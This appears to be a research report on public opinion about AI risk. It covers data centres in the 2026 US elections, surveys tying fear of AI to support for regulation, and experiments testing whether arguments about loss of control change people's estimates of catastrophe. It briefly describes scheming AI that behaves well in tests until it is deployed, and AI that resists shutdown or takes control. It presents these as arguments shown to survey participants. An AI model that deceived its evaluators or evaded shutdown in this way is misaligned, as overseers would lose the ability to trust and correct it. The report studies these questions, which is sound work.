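Democrats won both houses of Congress in the US elections of 3 November 2026. The political argument about AI that autumn was largely about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), exit polls found that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) treated a similar finding as proof that the election had been about data centres.

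Other surveys of voters seem to contradict this. In the Associated Press's voter poll, about four in ten named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI came last in its post-election poll, with 1% naming it as what drove their vote (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026).

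The results are compatible, because a voter can call data centres a major factor and say the same of prices, health care and the president. The table shows how much the answers depend on the question asked.

| Poll | What people said about AI or data centres | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October 2026 | The most important issue in deciding their vote | under 0.5% |
| Cygnal, November 2026 | What drove their vote | 1% |
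| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | The most important problem facing the country | 3% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Washington should prioritise it | 21% |
| Public First, June 2026, 15 countries | Among their top concerns for the next five years | just over a third |
| CBS News exit poll, November 2026 | A major factor in their vote | over half |

Even the exit poll doesn't show that AI changed many votes. CBS News found that most opponents of data centres backed Democrats, but many of them would have done so anyway. Most Republicans also opposed having a data centre built in their area, and they still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Some of those candidates may have opposed data centres too, but it is hard to see the issue as decisive.

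Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI did not seem to decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures, which is probably right. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, gives AI a larger role, writing that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. Campaigns certainly behaved as if AI might sway votes. Hashim and colleagues found that the Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned AI and data centres in its messaging for almost half of the key battleground races. One advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. Campaigners thought these messages would work, but they may have been wrong.

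Hashim and colleagues also argue that an issue can swing an election without ranking high among voters' concerns. Gun safety and abortion have never been top-five issues for most voters, but both have enough single-issue voters to matter. AI could become a similar issue, but its single-issue voters make up half a percent of the electorate, so they could decide only a very close race, and they may not all want the same thing.

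In *Data Center Doldrums*, Lundry (2026) tracked 47 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states. The side that wanted to restrict data centres won 46 of them, with 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. But Lundry, a pollster, interprets these as votes about affordability, with data centres as the visible part of the problem.

These votes are weak evidence of how people view loss of control. People objected to higher electricity bills, water use and environmental damage. In Buchanan's focus groups, some also wondered whether the buildings would expand surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, came closer to the subject when he told the same panel that voters felt the world was "less and less in their control". But he meant control over their own lives, which people can lose to an employer or a technology company even when the AI does exactly what its owner wants.

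AI was a low priority for voters, but they were not indifferent to regulating it. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Many people apparently want something done about AI but don't choose a candidate on that basis.

### Differences by sex, income, age and party

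In the Seismic survey, women and people on lower incomes were substantially more concerned than average about AI's negative effects, while optimism was concentrated among men and the better-off. People with lower incomes were also more concerned about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that wealthier people see AI as part of a system that already works for them, while poorer people see it as one more thing imposed on them. A simpler explanation is that losing a job is more dangerous for someone without savings. Neither explanation applies well to loss of control, which would harm wealthier people too.

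The difference between men and women may also explain some of the gap between voters and experts in the 18-scenario study, because 99 of the 118 experts were men, compared with about half of the voters. If male experts are more relaxed about AI partly because men in general are, expertise reassures people less than the gap suggests.

There is little evidence on how concern varies with age. In the Seismic survey, 60% of students were concerned that they would struggle to find work in a world with AI, barely more than the 57% of all respondents who were concerned about AI's effect on jobs, and the questions were different. Mamo met young union members in Michigan who were frightened for careers they had only just begun, and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, heard the same fear from Stanford students who were skilled programmers. Without similar conversations with older workers,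 these accounts can't show that the fear is particular to young people.

Democrats and Republicans differ less on AI than one might expect from American politics. They agree on keeping AI under human control, and Labow reports that similar shares of each also wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and promoting technological innovation. They were further apart on limiting environmental harm and on competition with other countries. Persily saw little difference between the parties in the places that voted to restrict data centres. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue, with 23% of adults trusting the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusting the Republicans more, and 39% saying that neither could do it well.

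## Whether people who fear AI more also want more regulation

People who think AI is dangerous are more likely than others to want it slowed down or partly banned. The link was strong in an American survey from 2023. In a seven-country survey from December 2025, people who saw AI as a risk were only slightly more likely to say it needs regulation, but they cared more about what the regulation was for. Surveys like these compare different people at one moment, so they can't show whether making someone more afraid of AI would increase that person's support for regulation.

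### Fear, trust and support for slowing AI

The Sentience Institute, which researches how people relate to AI, runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Between May and July 2023, 1,099 American adults answered a special edition on safety and regulation, described in *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023). The sample matched the census in age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used the answers to study who wants AI restricted.

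One scale measures support for slowing AI down, and another measures support for banning advanced AI. Each score is the average of a respondent's ratings of three statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The slowing scale covers support for public campaigns to slow AI development, support for government regulation that slows it, and opposition to such regulation (reverse-scored). The banning scale covers a ban on developing AI smarter than humans, a global ban on data centres large enough to train such AI, and a global ban on developing sentience in AI, meaning a capacity for experiences such as pain. The average scores were 4.8 for slowing and 4.7 for banning, a little above the midpoint of 4.

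Perceived risk is the average of four ratings on the same seven-point scale. They cover whether AI is likely to cause human extinction, and whether it may harm the respondent, people in the United States and future generations. Respondents agreed most that AI may harm future generations (5.1 on average) and least that it is likely to cause extinction (3.9). Someone who worries about jobs but thinks extinction is absurd can still get a high score, so the scale measures fear of AI in general. The question closest to loss of control, about whether an AI's creators can control all its current and future versions, is instead part of the measure of trust in companies.

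Bullock and colleagues put perceived risk and three kinds of trust into one statistical model, along with age, gender, income, education, ethnicity, politics and exposure to AI. The table gives the standardised coefficients.

| Predictor | Slowing AI development | Banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government | 0.16 | 0.12 |
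| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | 0.05 (consistent with zero) |

A standardised coefficient measures both the predictor and the outcome in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person is from the average. If two people are alike in everything else in the model, but one is a standard deviation higher on perceived risk, the model predicts that this person will be 0.49 standard deviations more supportive of slowing AI. On the original seven-point scales, 1.6 points more perceived risk goes with about 0.8 points more support for slowing AI and about one point more support for bans.

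These are large differences for survey research. Age, gender and the other background characteristics explained only 8% of the variation in support for slowing AI and 6% for bans. Adding the trust measures raised the figures to 28% and 20%, and adding perceived risk raised both to 46%. That left more than half of the variation unexplained, so many people must have feared AI without wanting it stopped, or the reverse.

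The result for trust in government is much less solid. Bullock and colleagues conclude that people who trust the government more also support regulation more, but the simple correlations between their government-trust scale and the two policy scales were close to zero. Two of the scale's three questions are also about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which a person can believe without trusting them. On the one question that mentions trust, people who trusted governments more were less supportive of slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28) and of bans (−0.20). They also tended to trust companies and AI itself. Trust in government is associated with more support only after controlling for trust in companies and AI, and the coefficient for the question that mentions trust is just 0.08.

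Perceived risk predicts support in every version of the model, but some of the link may come from people's habit of agreeing with survey statements. Agreeing raises the score on all four risk statements and all three ban statements, so someone with this habit will appear both more afraid of AI and more supportive of bans. The data show signs of this habit. According to the Sentience Institute, among people with an opinion on each statement, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI, yet 37% agreed that they opposed it. Some respondents probably agreed with both. The slowing scale includes the reversed statement, which partly cancels out the habit. This could be one reason perceived risk predicts support for slowing less strongly than support for bans.

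It is not yet clear from later editions of AIMS how well the result holds up. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared two American samples from late 2024, one that closely matched the census and one from the recruitment website Prolific. The Prolific sample felt less threatened by AI (4.5 against 4.7 on a seven-point scale) and was less likely to support a ban on developing sentient AI (57% against 66%). That fits the 2023 pattern, but the Prolific sample was also better educated, more liberal and more used to AI, any of which could explain the difference. The comparison did not repeat the 2023 model. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions another wave and a supplement in 2025 but does not give results.

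The differences between the samples may also help explain why Rethink Priorities, which recruited through Prolific, found less support for a pause than YouGov did.

### Who wants stricter oversight in Germany and Spain

*Survey evidence on public support for AI safety oversight* (Vesely and Kim, 2024) asked 1,430 people in Germany and 1,434 in Spain in September 2023 whether they supported "much stricter regulatory oversight over safety of commercial artificial intelligence research". In Germany, 62.2% somewhat or strongly supported it and 10.4% opposed it. In Spain, 63.5% supported it and 11.9% opposed it. About a quarter in each country had no preference.

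The surveys did not measure how much people feared AI. The question was about safety, but people could support stricter oversight for many reasons. The surveys did measure general willingness to take risks. In both countries, support was higher among people who avoid risks, older people, people more willing to share without expecting anything in return, and people who wait for others to try a new invention first. Patience, or willingness to give something up today for a later benefit, predicted support only in Germany. Income, education and household size made no clear difference.

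All of these links were weak. The full set of predictors explained 10% of the variation in support in Spain and 13% in Germany, compared with 46% in AIMS. This difference isn't surprising, because asking whether AI will harm future generations is similar to asking whether it should be slowed down, while a person's general appetite for risk relates to many things besides AI.

Respondents who expected AI to replace more of the workers in their occupation within ten years were slightly less supportive of strict oversight. The standardised coefficient was −0.11 in Germany and −0.07 in Spain, where the result was only marginally significant. Vesely and Kim suggest two explanations. These respondents may think that safety rules would increase trust in AI and so speed up its use by employers. Or they may want laws that protect jobs directly, and worry that safety legislation would draw attention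 away from such laws. The second explanation resembles the distraction hypothesis in reverse, since concern about an immediate harm would reduce support for safety rules.

A simpler explanation may be that the question asked only for a forecast. Someone who expects AI to replace half of their colleagues may be impressed by the technology or plan to benefit from it. Answers to a separate question about AI's effect on respondents' own economic well-being didn't predict support in either country. The surveys therefore provide little evidence about whether *fear* of losing a job makes people want safety rules.

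### Which rules people prefer in seven countries

Most polls measure whether people want regulation, but Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked what kind they want. Their study, published in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* in July 2026, surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, with at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States.

The study used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented proposals. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation. Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally. Because the researchers set these features at random, a difference in how often people chose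 proposals with a given feature shows the effect of that feature.

The aim of a proposal affected people's choices most, with proposals for safety chosen about 56% of the time and proposals for innovation about 44%, a 12-point gap. People also preferred government authorities to firms and international rules to national ones, but only by about three points each. The preference for safety was slightly larger in warfare than in the workplace or policing. The introduction to the warfare questions mentioned weapons operating with limited or no human oversight, whereas "AI harms" in the other two areas would more naturally mean lost jobs or biased surveillance, so the overall result is about protection from AI in general.

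The preference for safety was 22 points in Britain, 21 in Germany, 17 in the United States, 14 in South Africa and 9 in Brazil, but only 3 in India and 1 in China, both small enough to be due to chance. Lundgren and Tallberg's statement that the preference holds across countries is therefore a little too strong. Countries also differed on the other features. Chinese respondents favoured government authorities by 10 points and national rules by 4, while Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms to write the rules.

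Before the experiment, respondents rated whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to society and how predictable its consequences are. They preferred safety over innovation more strongly if they saw AI as a risk rather than an opportunity, if they found its consequences unpredictable, or if they expected it to affect them badly.

But the link was much weaker when the question was simply whether AI requires regulation. Seeing AI as a risk had a correlation of 0.11 with agreeing that it requires regulation, whereas in AIMS the correlation between perceived risk and support for slowing AI was 0.60. A correlation of 0.11 means one answer accounts for about 1% of the variation in the other. People who found AI's consequences more unpredictable were, if anything, slightly less likely to say it needs regulation (a correlation of −0.07).

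Part of the explanation is that people can be enthusiastic about AI and still want it regulated. Chinese respondents were the most optimistic of the seven countries, and also agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation. Campaigners testing messages have also found people who support rules without fearing catastrophe. It is harder to be enthusiastic about AI and want it slowed or banned. Careless answers may also have weakened the correlation, since 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check.

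The low correlation also obscures a nonlinear pattern. When Lundgren and Tallberg compared people within the same country and adjusted for age, education, income and other characteristics, those who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on the seven-point regulation question than those who saw it as an opportunity. People who chose the midpoint scored lowest, 0.21 points below those who saw AI as an opportunity, perhaps because they had no strong views on AI and so no strong wish to regulate it. The 0.63-point gap was about as large as the gap between people with high and low levels of education.

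### Why frightening people might not change their support

These results don't show that a briefing about loss of control would increase support for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg write that perceptions of risk "shape" preferences, but they randomly assigned only the features of the proposals, not the respondents' fears. People who see AI as a risk differ from optimists in many other ways, and those differences may explain their preferences.

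A general distrust of technology could produce both fear of AI and support for regulating it. Someone who dislikes social media, self-checkout tills and most Silicon Valley products will probably say that AI is harmful and that the government should slow it down. If a briefing convinces this person that AI could also escape human control, they become more afraid, but their support for a slowdown can hardly rise because they already wanted one.

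The AIMS analysis partly addresses this problem. It controls for trust in AI companies, chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI, and perceived risk still strongly predicts support. But a few survey questions are an imperfect measure of trust, and none of these covered technology other than AI. The German and Spanish surveys included questions about new inventions in general, with mixed results. People slow to adopt inventions were more supportive of oversight in both countries, but those who called themselves sceptical of inventions were less supportive in Spain and not clearly different in Germany. Distrust of technology may therefore explain some of the link between perceived risk and support, but these surveys can't show how much.

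Support for regulation could also lead people to fear AI. Someone who opposes AI companies for political reasons, or whose friends do, may come to believe the worst claims about their products. In a survey, that person would give the same answers as someone who learned about the dangers and then decided that AI needed rules.

Answering one question can also affect answers to the next. A respondent who has just agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction may feel foolish opposing a ban on AI smarter than humans. AIMS put its blocks of questions on risk, safety and AI development in random order, so no block always came before another, but earlier blocks could still affect later answers. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that the survey's focus on risk may have influenced people's answers. In AIMS, 69% supported a six-month pause, compared with 58% to 61% in YouGov's polling that April.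 The extra questions about danger may have contributed to the gap, although the samples and dates also differed.

Bullock and colleagues tested whether a single underlying factor could account for most of the variation in their measures, though they don't regard the test as conclusive. The factor accounted for 37%, below the 50% at which researchers usually start to worry. In the seven-country survey, everyone was asked about risk shortly before being asked about regulation. The correlation between the two answers was still only 0.11, so the question order can't have created much of a link.

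A typical briefing might raise support for slowing AI only slightly, even if the whole AIMS coefficient were causal. In that case, a text that raised perceived risk by a quarter of a standard deviation, or 0.4 points on the seven-point scale, would raise support by about 0.2 points. The rise would be smaller if distrust, political loyalties or question order explain part of the coefficient, unless the text also persuaded people by means other than fear.

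## How people respond to a written argument that AI could escape control

Most people don't change their estimate of AI risk after reading a few lines of argument about it. When researchers asked Americans for a probability of catastrophe, showed them a short argument and asked again, 65% gave the same answer. Full-length articles and videos seem to have more effect, though most of the evidence comes from studies without a control group. People who reject the danger most often say that other problems matter more. Few say that humans will always control AI, the belief that arguments about loss of control are meant to change.

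### A probability before and after reading

For AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Grace and Young collected arguments for existential risk from AI and then tested them on the public. They describe the results in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024). They surveyed about 570 Americans across four polls, 500 of them in the main poll, and recruited them through the website Positly. They call the project "small and scrappy" and did not check carefully for errors.

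Each participant first gave a p(doom), an estimate of the probability that very advanced AI, if humanity developed it, would cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". The participant then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a p(doom) again.

In the main poll, 20% of participants (about 100 people) raised their estimate, 15% (about 75) lowered it and 65% kept it the same. If the arguments had no overall effect, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in 15. Among people who read one of the ten real arguments (the eleventh was a decoy about music), the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

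An average rise of 1.3 points can hide large individual changes. It could result from some people raising their estimates by 14 points and others lowering theirs by 10. Some of the changes are also hard to take at face value. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

### What counterarguments do

Grace and Young's original list has one to three objections under each argument. Of the 40 participants who saw the objections as well, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. A split that uneven would happen by chance only about once in 80 times, so it is probably not a fluke. Estimates rose overall in the two of the four polls where Grace and Young removed the objections.

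About the same share of people raised their estimate in the poll with objections (18%) as in the main poll without them (20%). But 53% lowered their estimate with objections, compared with 15% without. The objections may therefore have mainly affected people who would otherwise have kept the same estimate. People were not randomly assigned to the two polls, so other differences between the polls could have contributed.

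We can't tell from these polls whether the objections had an effect because they were good or because they came last. A reader of the AI Impacts post suggested printing a reply under each objection, which would help separate these explanations. Either way, results from a one-sided page probably overstate how well the same argument would do in a public debate, where opponents can answer it. A page also can't respond to a reader's own doubts, as people could at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 that combined arguments with discussion.

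### Sliders, buttons and text boxes

Before reading anything, participants gave an average p(doom) of 24%, but the median was 11%. Both figures describe the same answers. Suppose nine people give these estimates:

0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 11%, 20%, 37%, 60%, 80%

The median is the middle answer, 11%. The answers add up to 216, so the mean is 216 ÷ 9 = 24%. The three highest answers account for 177 of the 216 points, and the other six are all below the mean. If the most worried person had said 98% instead of 80%, the mean would rise to 26% and the median would stay at 11%. A few very worried people can therefore raise the mean far above the typical participant's estimate. This is probably also why the median and the mean differ in Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey.

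The way people entered their answers also affected their estimates. Some typed a number, some moved a slider, and some clicked a button for a range, such as 5–25%. People who used buttons gave substantially lower initial estimates. Young thinks the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable, and Grace agrees.

People who used sliders changed their answers much more often than the others, in both directions. Someone who doesn't remember their first number will struggle to select it again with a slider, so some people who appeared to change their minds may have been trying to give the same answer.

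Buttons cause a different problem, because the researchers have to turn each range into a single number. They used something like the geometric mean, which is √(5 × 25), or about 11%, for the 5–25% button and about 2% for the 1–5% button. If a person's real estimate rises from 4% to 6%, they switch buttons and the analysis records a rise of nine points. The overall median of 11% is so close to the value of the 5–25% button that it may partly be a product of this scoring. Switching buttons usually takes a larger change of mind than typing a new number, yet people with buttons changed their answers about as often as people who typed, which surprised Grace.

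### Which arguments raised estimates

The table groups the arguments by how well they did at raising p(doom).

| Position | Argument | What it says |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Human non-alignment | AI gives some people the power to bring about a future that others would find catastrophic |
| Top | Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up the development of other dangerous technologies and puts them in more hands |
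| Top | Loss of control via speed | Events move too fast for people to make real choices |
| Middle | Second species | Humans dominate other animals because they are smarter, so smarter AI will dominate humans |
| Middle | Competent non-aligned agents | Highly capable AI agents pursue goals that conflict with human welfare |
| Middle | Loss of control via inferiority | People leave most decisions to AI because it makes them better |
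| Near the bottom | Powerful black boxes | Nobody understands how AI systems work inside, so powerful ones may do great unintended damage |
| Near the bottom | Large impacts | AI will change society enormously, and large changes bring large risks |
| Near the bottom | Multi-agent dynamics | AI intensifies the kind of competition that leaves everyone worse off |
| Near the bottom | Music (control) | AI may contribute a great deal to music production |
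| Last | Expert opinion | Typical experts give existential catastrophe a probability of 0.4% to 5% |

Grace and Young describe the top three arguments as ordinary human processes getting out of hand. Two are about what people would do with AI, and only the third, about speed, involves a loss of control. Arguments in which AI becomes a rival ranked lower. This fits Quinnipiac's poll, which found greater fear of misuse.

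But the ranking depends on very few people. If Grace and Young divided the main sample evenly, about 45 people read each argument and about 16 of them changed their estimate. If a few of them had answered differently, an argument could have moved from the top of the table to the middle.

The result for expert opinion surprised Grace, because people so often cite experts when they defend concern about existential risk. A reader of the post suggested that the result arose because more than half of the participants began with a p(doom) above 5%, so those who trusted the experts would have had to lower theirs. If all nine people in the example above moved halfway towards 5%, three would go up, five would go down and one would stay the same. The mean would fall from 24% to 14.5%, so the argument would seem to have failed even though it had persuaded everyone.

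Higher expert estimates reached the public in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in a post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people learned that leading researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far more. If the same nine people moved their estimates halfway towards 20%, five would raise them and three would lower them. The mean would still fall, to 22%, because the three who lowered their estimates started so high.

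Grace and Young included the argument about music as a control. They introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it gave no reason to think so. Participants still found it the third most compelling of the eleven. Grace takes this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell an argument from random noise. A more charitable interpretation is that participants were rating the claim that AI will contribute to music, which is obviously true. The music argument ranked third from last at raising p(doom), so most of the real arguments did at least somewhat better.

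People's ratings of how compelling they find an argument are therefore a poor guide to whether it changes their estimates. The average ratings for all eleven arguments fell between 2 and 3 out of 5, so they barely distinguish the arguments. The control also affects how to interpret the rise of 1.3 points. People may change their answer simply because they are asked the same question twice, so an argument's effect is the rise after reading it minus the rise after reading the control text about music.

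### Longer articles, essays and explainers

In December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that aims to raise public awareness of existential risks, had 500 Dutch and American adults read an article or watch a video about AI that had appeared in the news media. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction within a century rose 6.8 points, from 13.5% to 20.3%, which is about five times the rise in the AI Impacts poll.

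The study had no control group, so some of the rise could come from participants trying to please the researchers. But Grace and Young also asked the same people twice, and they found a much smaller rise. The length of the material is a likely reason for the difference, because whole articles and videos have room for examples and familiar experts, while each of the AI Impacts arguments was only a few sentences long. Familiarity may also have contributed, because ChatGPT was only weeks old in December 2022 and many participants may never have considered the question.

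In 2016, the blogger Scott Alexander ran the best early test with a control group. He assigned about 3,000 of his readers to read one of five essays, based on the last digit of their birth date, which is practically random. Four essays were about AI risk, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a computer simulation. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports that concern about AI risk rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale. The AI essays raised concern significantly more than the placebo did, but their effects did not differ significantly from one another.

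A month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained. This is some of the only evidence on whether such a change lasts, but more than a third of the participants didn't take the second survey. Alexander also left out the first question about concern for half of the sample, so that they had no earlier number to raise, and they changed in the same way as everyone else. He couldn't rule out that readers of his blog were being polite to him. They were also an unusual audience, with 60% already fairly familiar with the debate.

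The readers were less sure that human-level AI would arrive before 2100 (5.9 out of 10 after reading) than that a hostile superintelligence would defeat humans (7.1). After another ten years of progress in AI, doubt about human-level AI arriving by 2100 is much harder to defend, and an essay written today could give it less space.

Noah Wilson reports much larger shifts in *Effective AI Outreach*, a pilot study with 100 Americans. He recruited 80 through Prolific, and the other 20 were his friends and family. Each read one of four texts, which took about three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

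One text, an explainer on superintelligence, asks readers to imagine being eight years old, inheriting a $1 trillion company, and having to hire an adult to run it. Some applicants are honest, some only want the child's approval, and some are scheming to take the company. The child can judge them only by how they behave in a test, and schemers will behave well until they have the job. Developers have a similar problem because they can't understand an AI system's inner workings, so they select it by its behaviour. Of the 25 people who read this text, 13 said they were moderately or much more concerned, and 14 said they were moderately or much more supportive of regulation.

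Wilson concludes that influencing public perceptions is "highly tractable", but his study is too weak to establish that. It had no control group, and he didn't measure participants' concern before they read the text, but asked them afterwards how it had affected them. That question invites people to report a change, whereas participants in the AI Impacts polls could show that they were unmoved by repeating their earlier estimate. This difference may largely explain why 79% of Wilson's participants said they were more concerned, while only 20% of AI Impacts' participants raised their estimate.

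Wilson also cites a Cohen's *f* of 0.228 as evidence that the texts moderately affected concern, but here *f* measures how much the four groups differed from one another, not how much reading changed anyone's concern. Average scores were highest among readers of a story about gradual loss of control and lowest among readers of a text on how AI interprets its goals too literally. With 25 readers for each text, those differences weren't statistically significant either.

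### Why people rejected the extinction statement

Whether an argument persuades doubters also depends on why they doubt. In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS)'s one-sentence statement on extinction risk, and why. Its analysis, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, sorts the written answers of the 342 who disagreed by the reasons they gave, and an answer could contain more than one.

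| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it, for example because it isn't sentient | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

(Rethink Priorities' press release gives 7.9% for "not yet a threat", but that is the share who gave this reason together with "other problems matter more".)

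About 30 people, 3% of all respondents, wrote that people would control AI. One of them thought AI would "only do as programed", and another didn't see why someone couldn't just turn the computer off. The standard arguments for loss of control address both objections, with examples of systems that learned the wrong goal and reasons why an AI might resist shutdown. More people might have agreed with these objections if Rethink Priorities had listed them, because people answering an open question give only the reasons that come to mind.

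The same arguments are much less persuasive to people who think climate change is more urgent or who object to the comparison with nuclear war. One respondent wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." Younger people were more likely to say other problems mattered more (43.3%, compared with 27.8% of older people). Half of those who disagreed were 30 or under, so "older" here includes people in their thirties.

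The people who said "not yet" often saw no need to explain why a future danger didn't need attention now. One complained that Siri still couldn't reliably take down a text message. Another remembered writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity. Anyone trying to persuade them would have to explain why preparation takes time, which is not one of the four steps Grace and Young give.

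These answers are a rough guide at best. Rethink Priorities didn't weight the sample to match the population, and warns that people may not know their real reasons. The answers are three years old. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* (2026) reports on surveys that asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction in the next 100 years. The share who listed AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in December 2025 and 34% later in 2026. "Not yet" is presumably a less common objection now, but we can't know without repeating the question.

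### Three proposed psychological barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues think the problem has more to do with people's psychology than with their reasons. They propose three barriers that stop people from engaging with warnings about extinction. The experiments they cite for all three were about subjects other than AI.

The first barrier is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death cause anxiety, and people defend themselves by dismissing the message or holding more tightly to their existing beliefs. Trippenbach and colleagues infer from research on advertising and on conversations about cancer care that a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will catch people's attention, but that most people will then dismiss it.

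The Existential Risk Observatory's second study is some evidence against the idea that people dismiss frightening messages. It surveyed 350 Americans in April 2023, before and after they saw articles or videos about extinction. Average concern rose after all seven articles and videos, by between 0.7 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The largest rise in the estimated chance of extinction, 11 percentage points, followed an article in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. However, the study had no control group, and people may start to dismiss a frightening message only after the survey is over. Another experiment, on support for regulation, used articles that stressed fear or hope, but fear of AI isn't the same as a reminder of one's own death.

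The second barrier is that people underestimate exponential growth. If one grain of rice goes on the first square of a chessboard and the number doubles on each square after that, the 11th square holds 1,024 grains and the 64th holds more than nine quintillion. Most people guess far too low, and experiments have found the same mistake among highly educated people who knew about the bias. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that a scenario in which AI repeatedly improves itself will therefore feel unrealistic.

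They cite no experiment that tests this with AI. Alexander's readers did think human-level AI was much less likely to become superintelligent within one year (5.2 out of 10) than within 30 years (7.3), but anyone who reasons correctly will give the shorter period a lower score. One can also argue for loss of control without assuming exponential growth, since the argument about competent agents with the wrong goals doesn't depend on how fast they improve. The argument about speed does involve very rapid change, and it was among the three that did best in the AI Impacts poll.

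The third barrier is a lack of personal reference. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Films such as *The Terminator* give people images of one, but Trippenbach and colleagues worry that these films make the danger seem like fiction. However, only 2.9% of the people who rejected the extinction statement mentioned science fiction.

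A little evidence from AI suggests that this barrier exists. Google searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that any parent can imagine losing a child. In the AI Impacts poll, arguments about people and their tools did better than arguments about AI as a new species. Neither comparison isolates the effect of personal reference, because the suicides were also real, recent and widely reported.

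Trippenbach and colleagues discuss a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and affected public opinion and policy. They reply that nuclear war wasn't abstract to its audience, since everyone knew about Hiroshima and millions remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This reasonably defends the third barrier, but the film still counts against the first, because a film full of death should have made its viewers look away.

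## Experiments that compare long-term risks with immediate harms

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in 2024. Their main result was that people who read a few headlines about AI as an existential threat rated it as slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe, but didn't consistently rate its immediate harms as less likely or less serious. The experiments are the most direct test of the distraction hypothesis in individuals, although one of their results points towards distraction. The critics behind the hypothesis also worried that lawmakers, funders and companies would be distracted, which the experiments did not test.

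### What participants read and rated

Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants at random to four groups. One read five headlines about existential risks from AI, each with a short lead text. A second read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect how the groups responded.

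The control group read nothing, so a comparison with it doesn't separate the effect of reading about extinction from the effect of reading anything about AI. Scott Alexander avoided this problem in an experiment on his blog readers by giving some of them a placebo essay.

After the headlines, participants rated statements about existential risks, immediate harms and benefits on up to three measures:

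- **Capability:** how likely it is that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the outcome
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome is within the next ten years
- **Impact:** how significant the outcome would be if it occurred

| | February 2024 (Study 1) | May 2024 (Study 2) | June 2024 (Study 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3,000 in the US | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | 4,800 in the US |
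| Capability scale | 1–5 | not used | 1–5 and 1–10 |
| Likelihood and impact scales | not used | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Statements rated for each kind of outcome | one | one | all |
| Hypotheses registered in advance | 18 | 27 | 24 |

All participants came from Prolific, in samples balanced for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, filing their hypotheses before collecting the data, so readers can check that they didn't choose the hypotheses to fit the results.

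The capability question has no obvious answer for someone who thinks AI could cause extinction but almost certainly won't. After the February experiment, Hoes and Gilardi realised that the question might also mix up likelihood and impact, so they asked about those separately in May. In June they used all three measures, partly to see whether the earlier results would hold up.

### Immediate harms seem more likely, but not more serious

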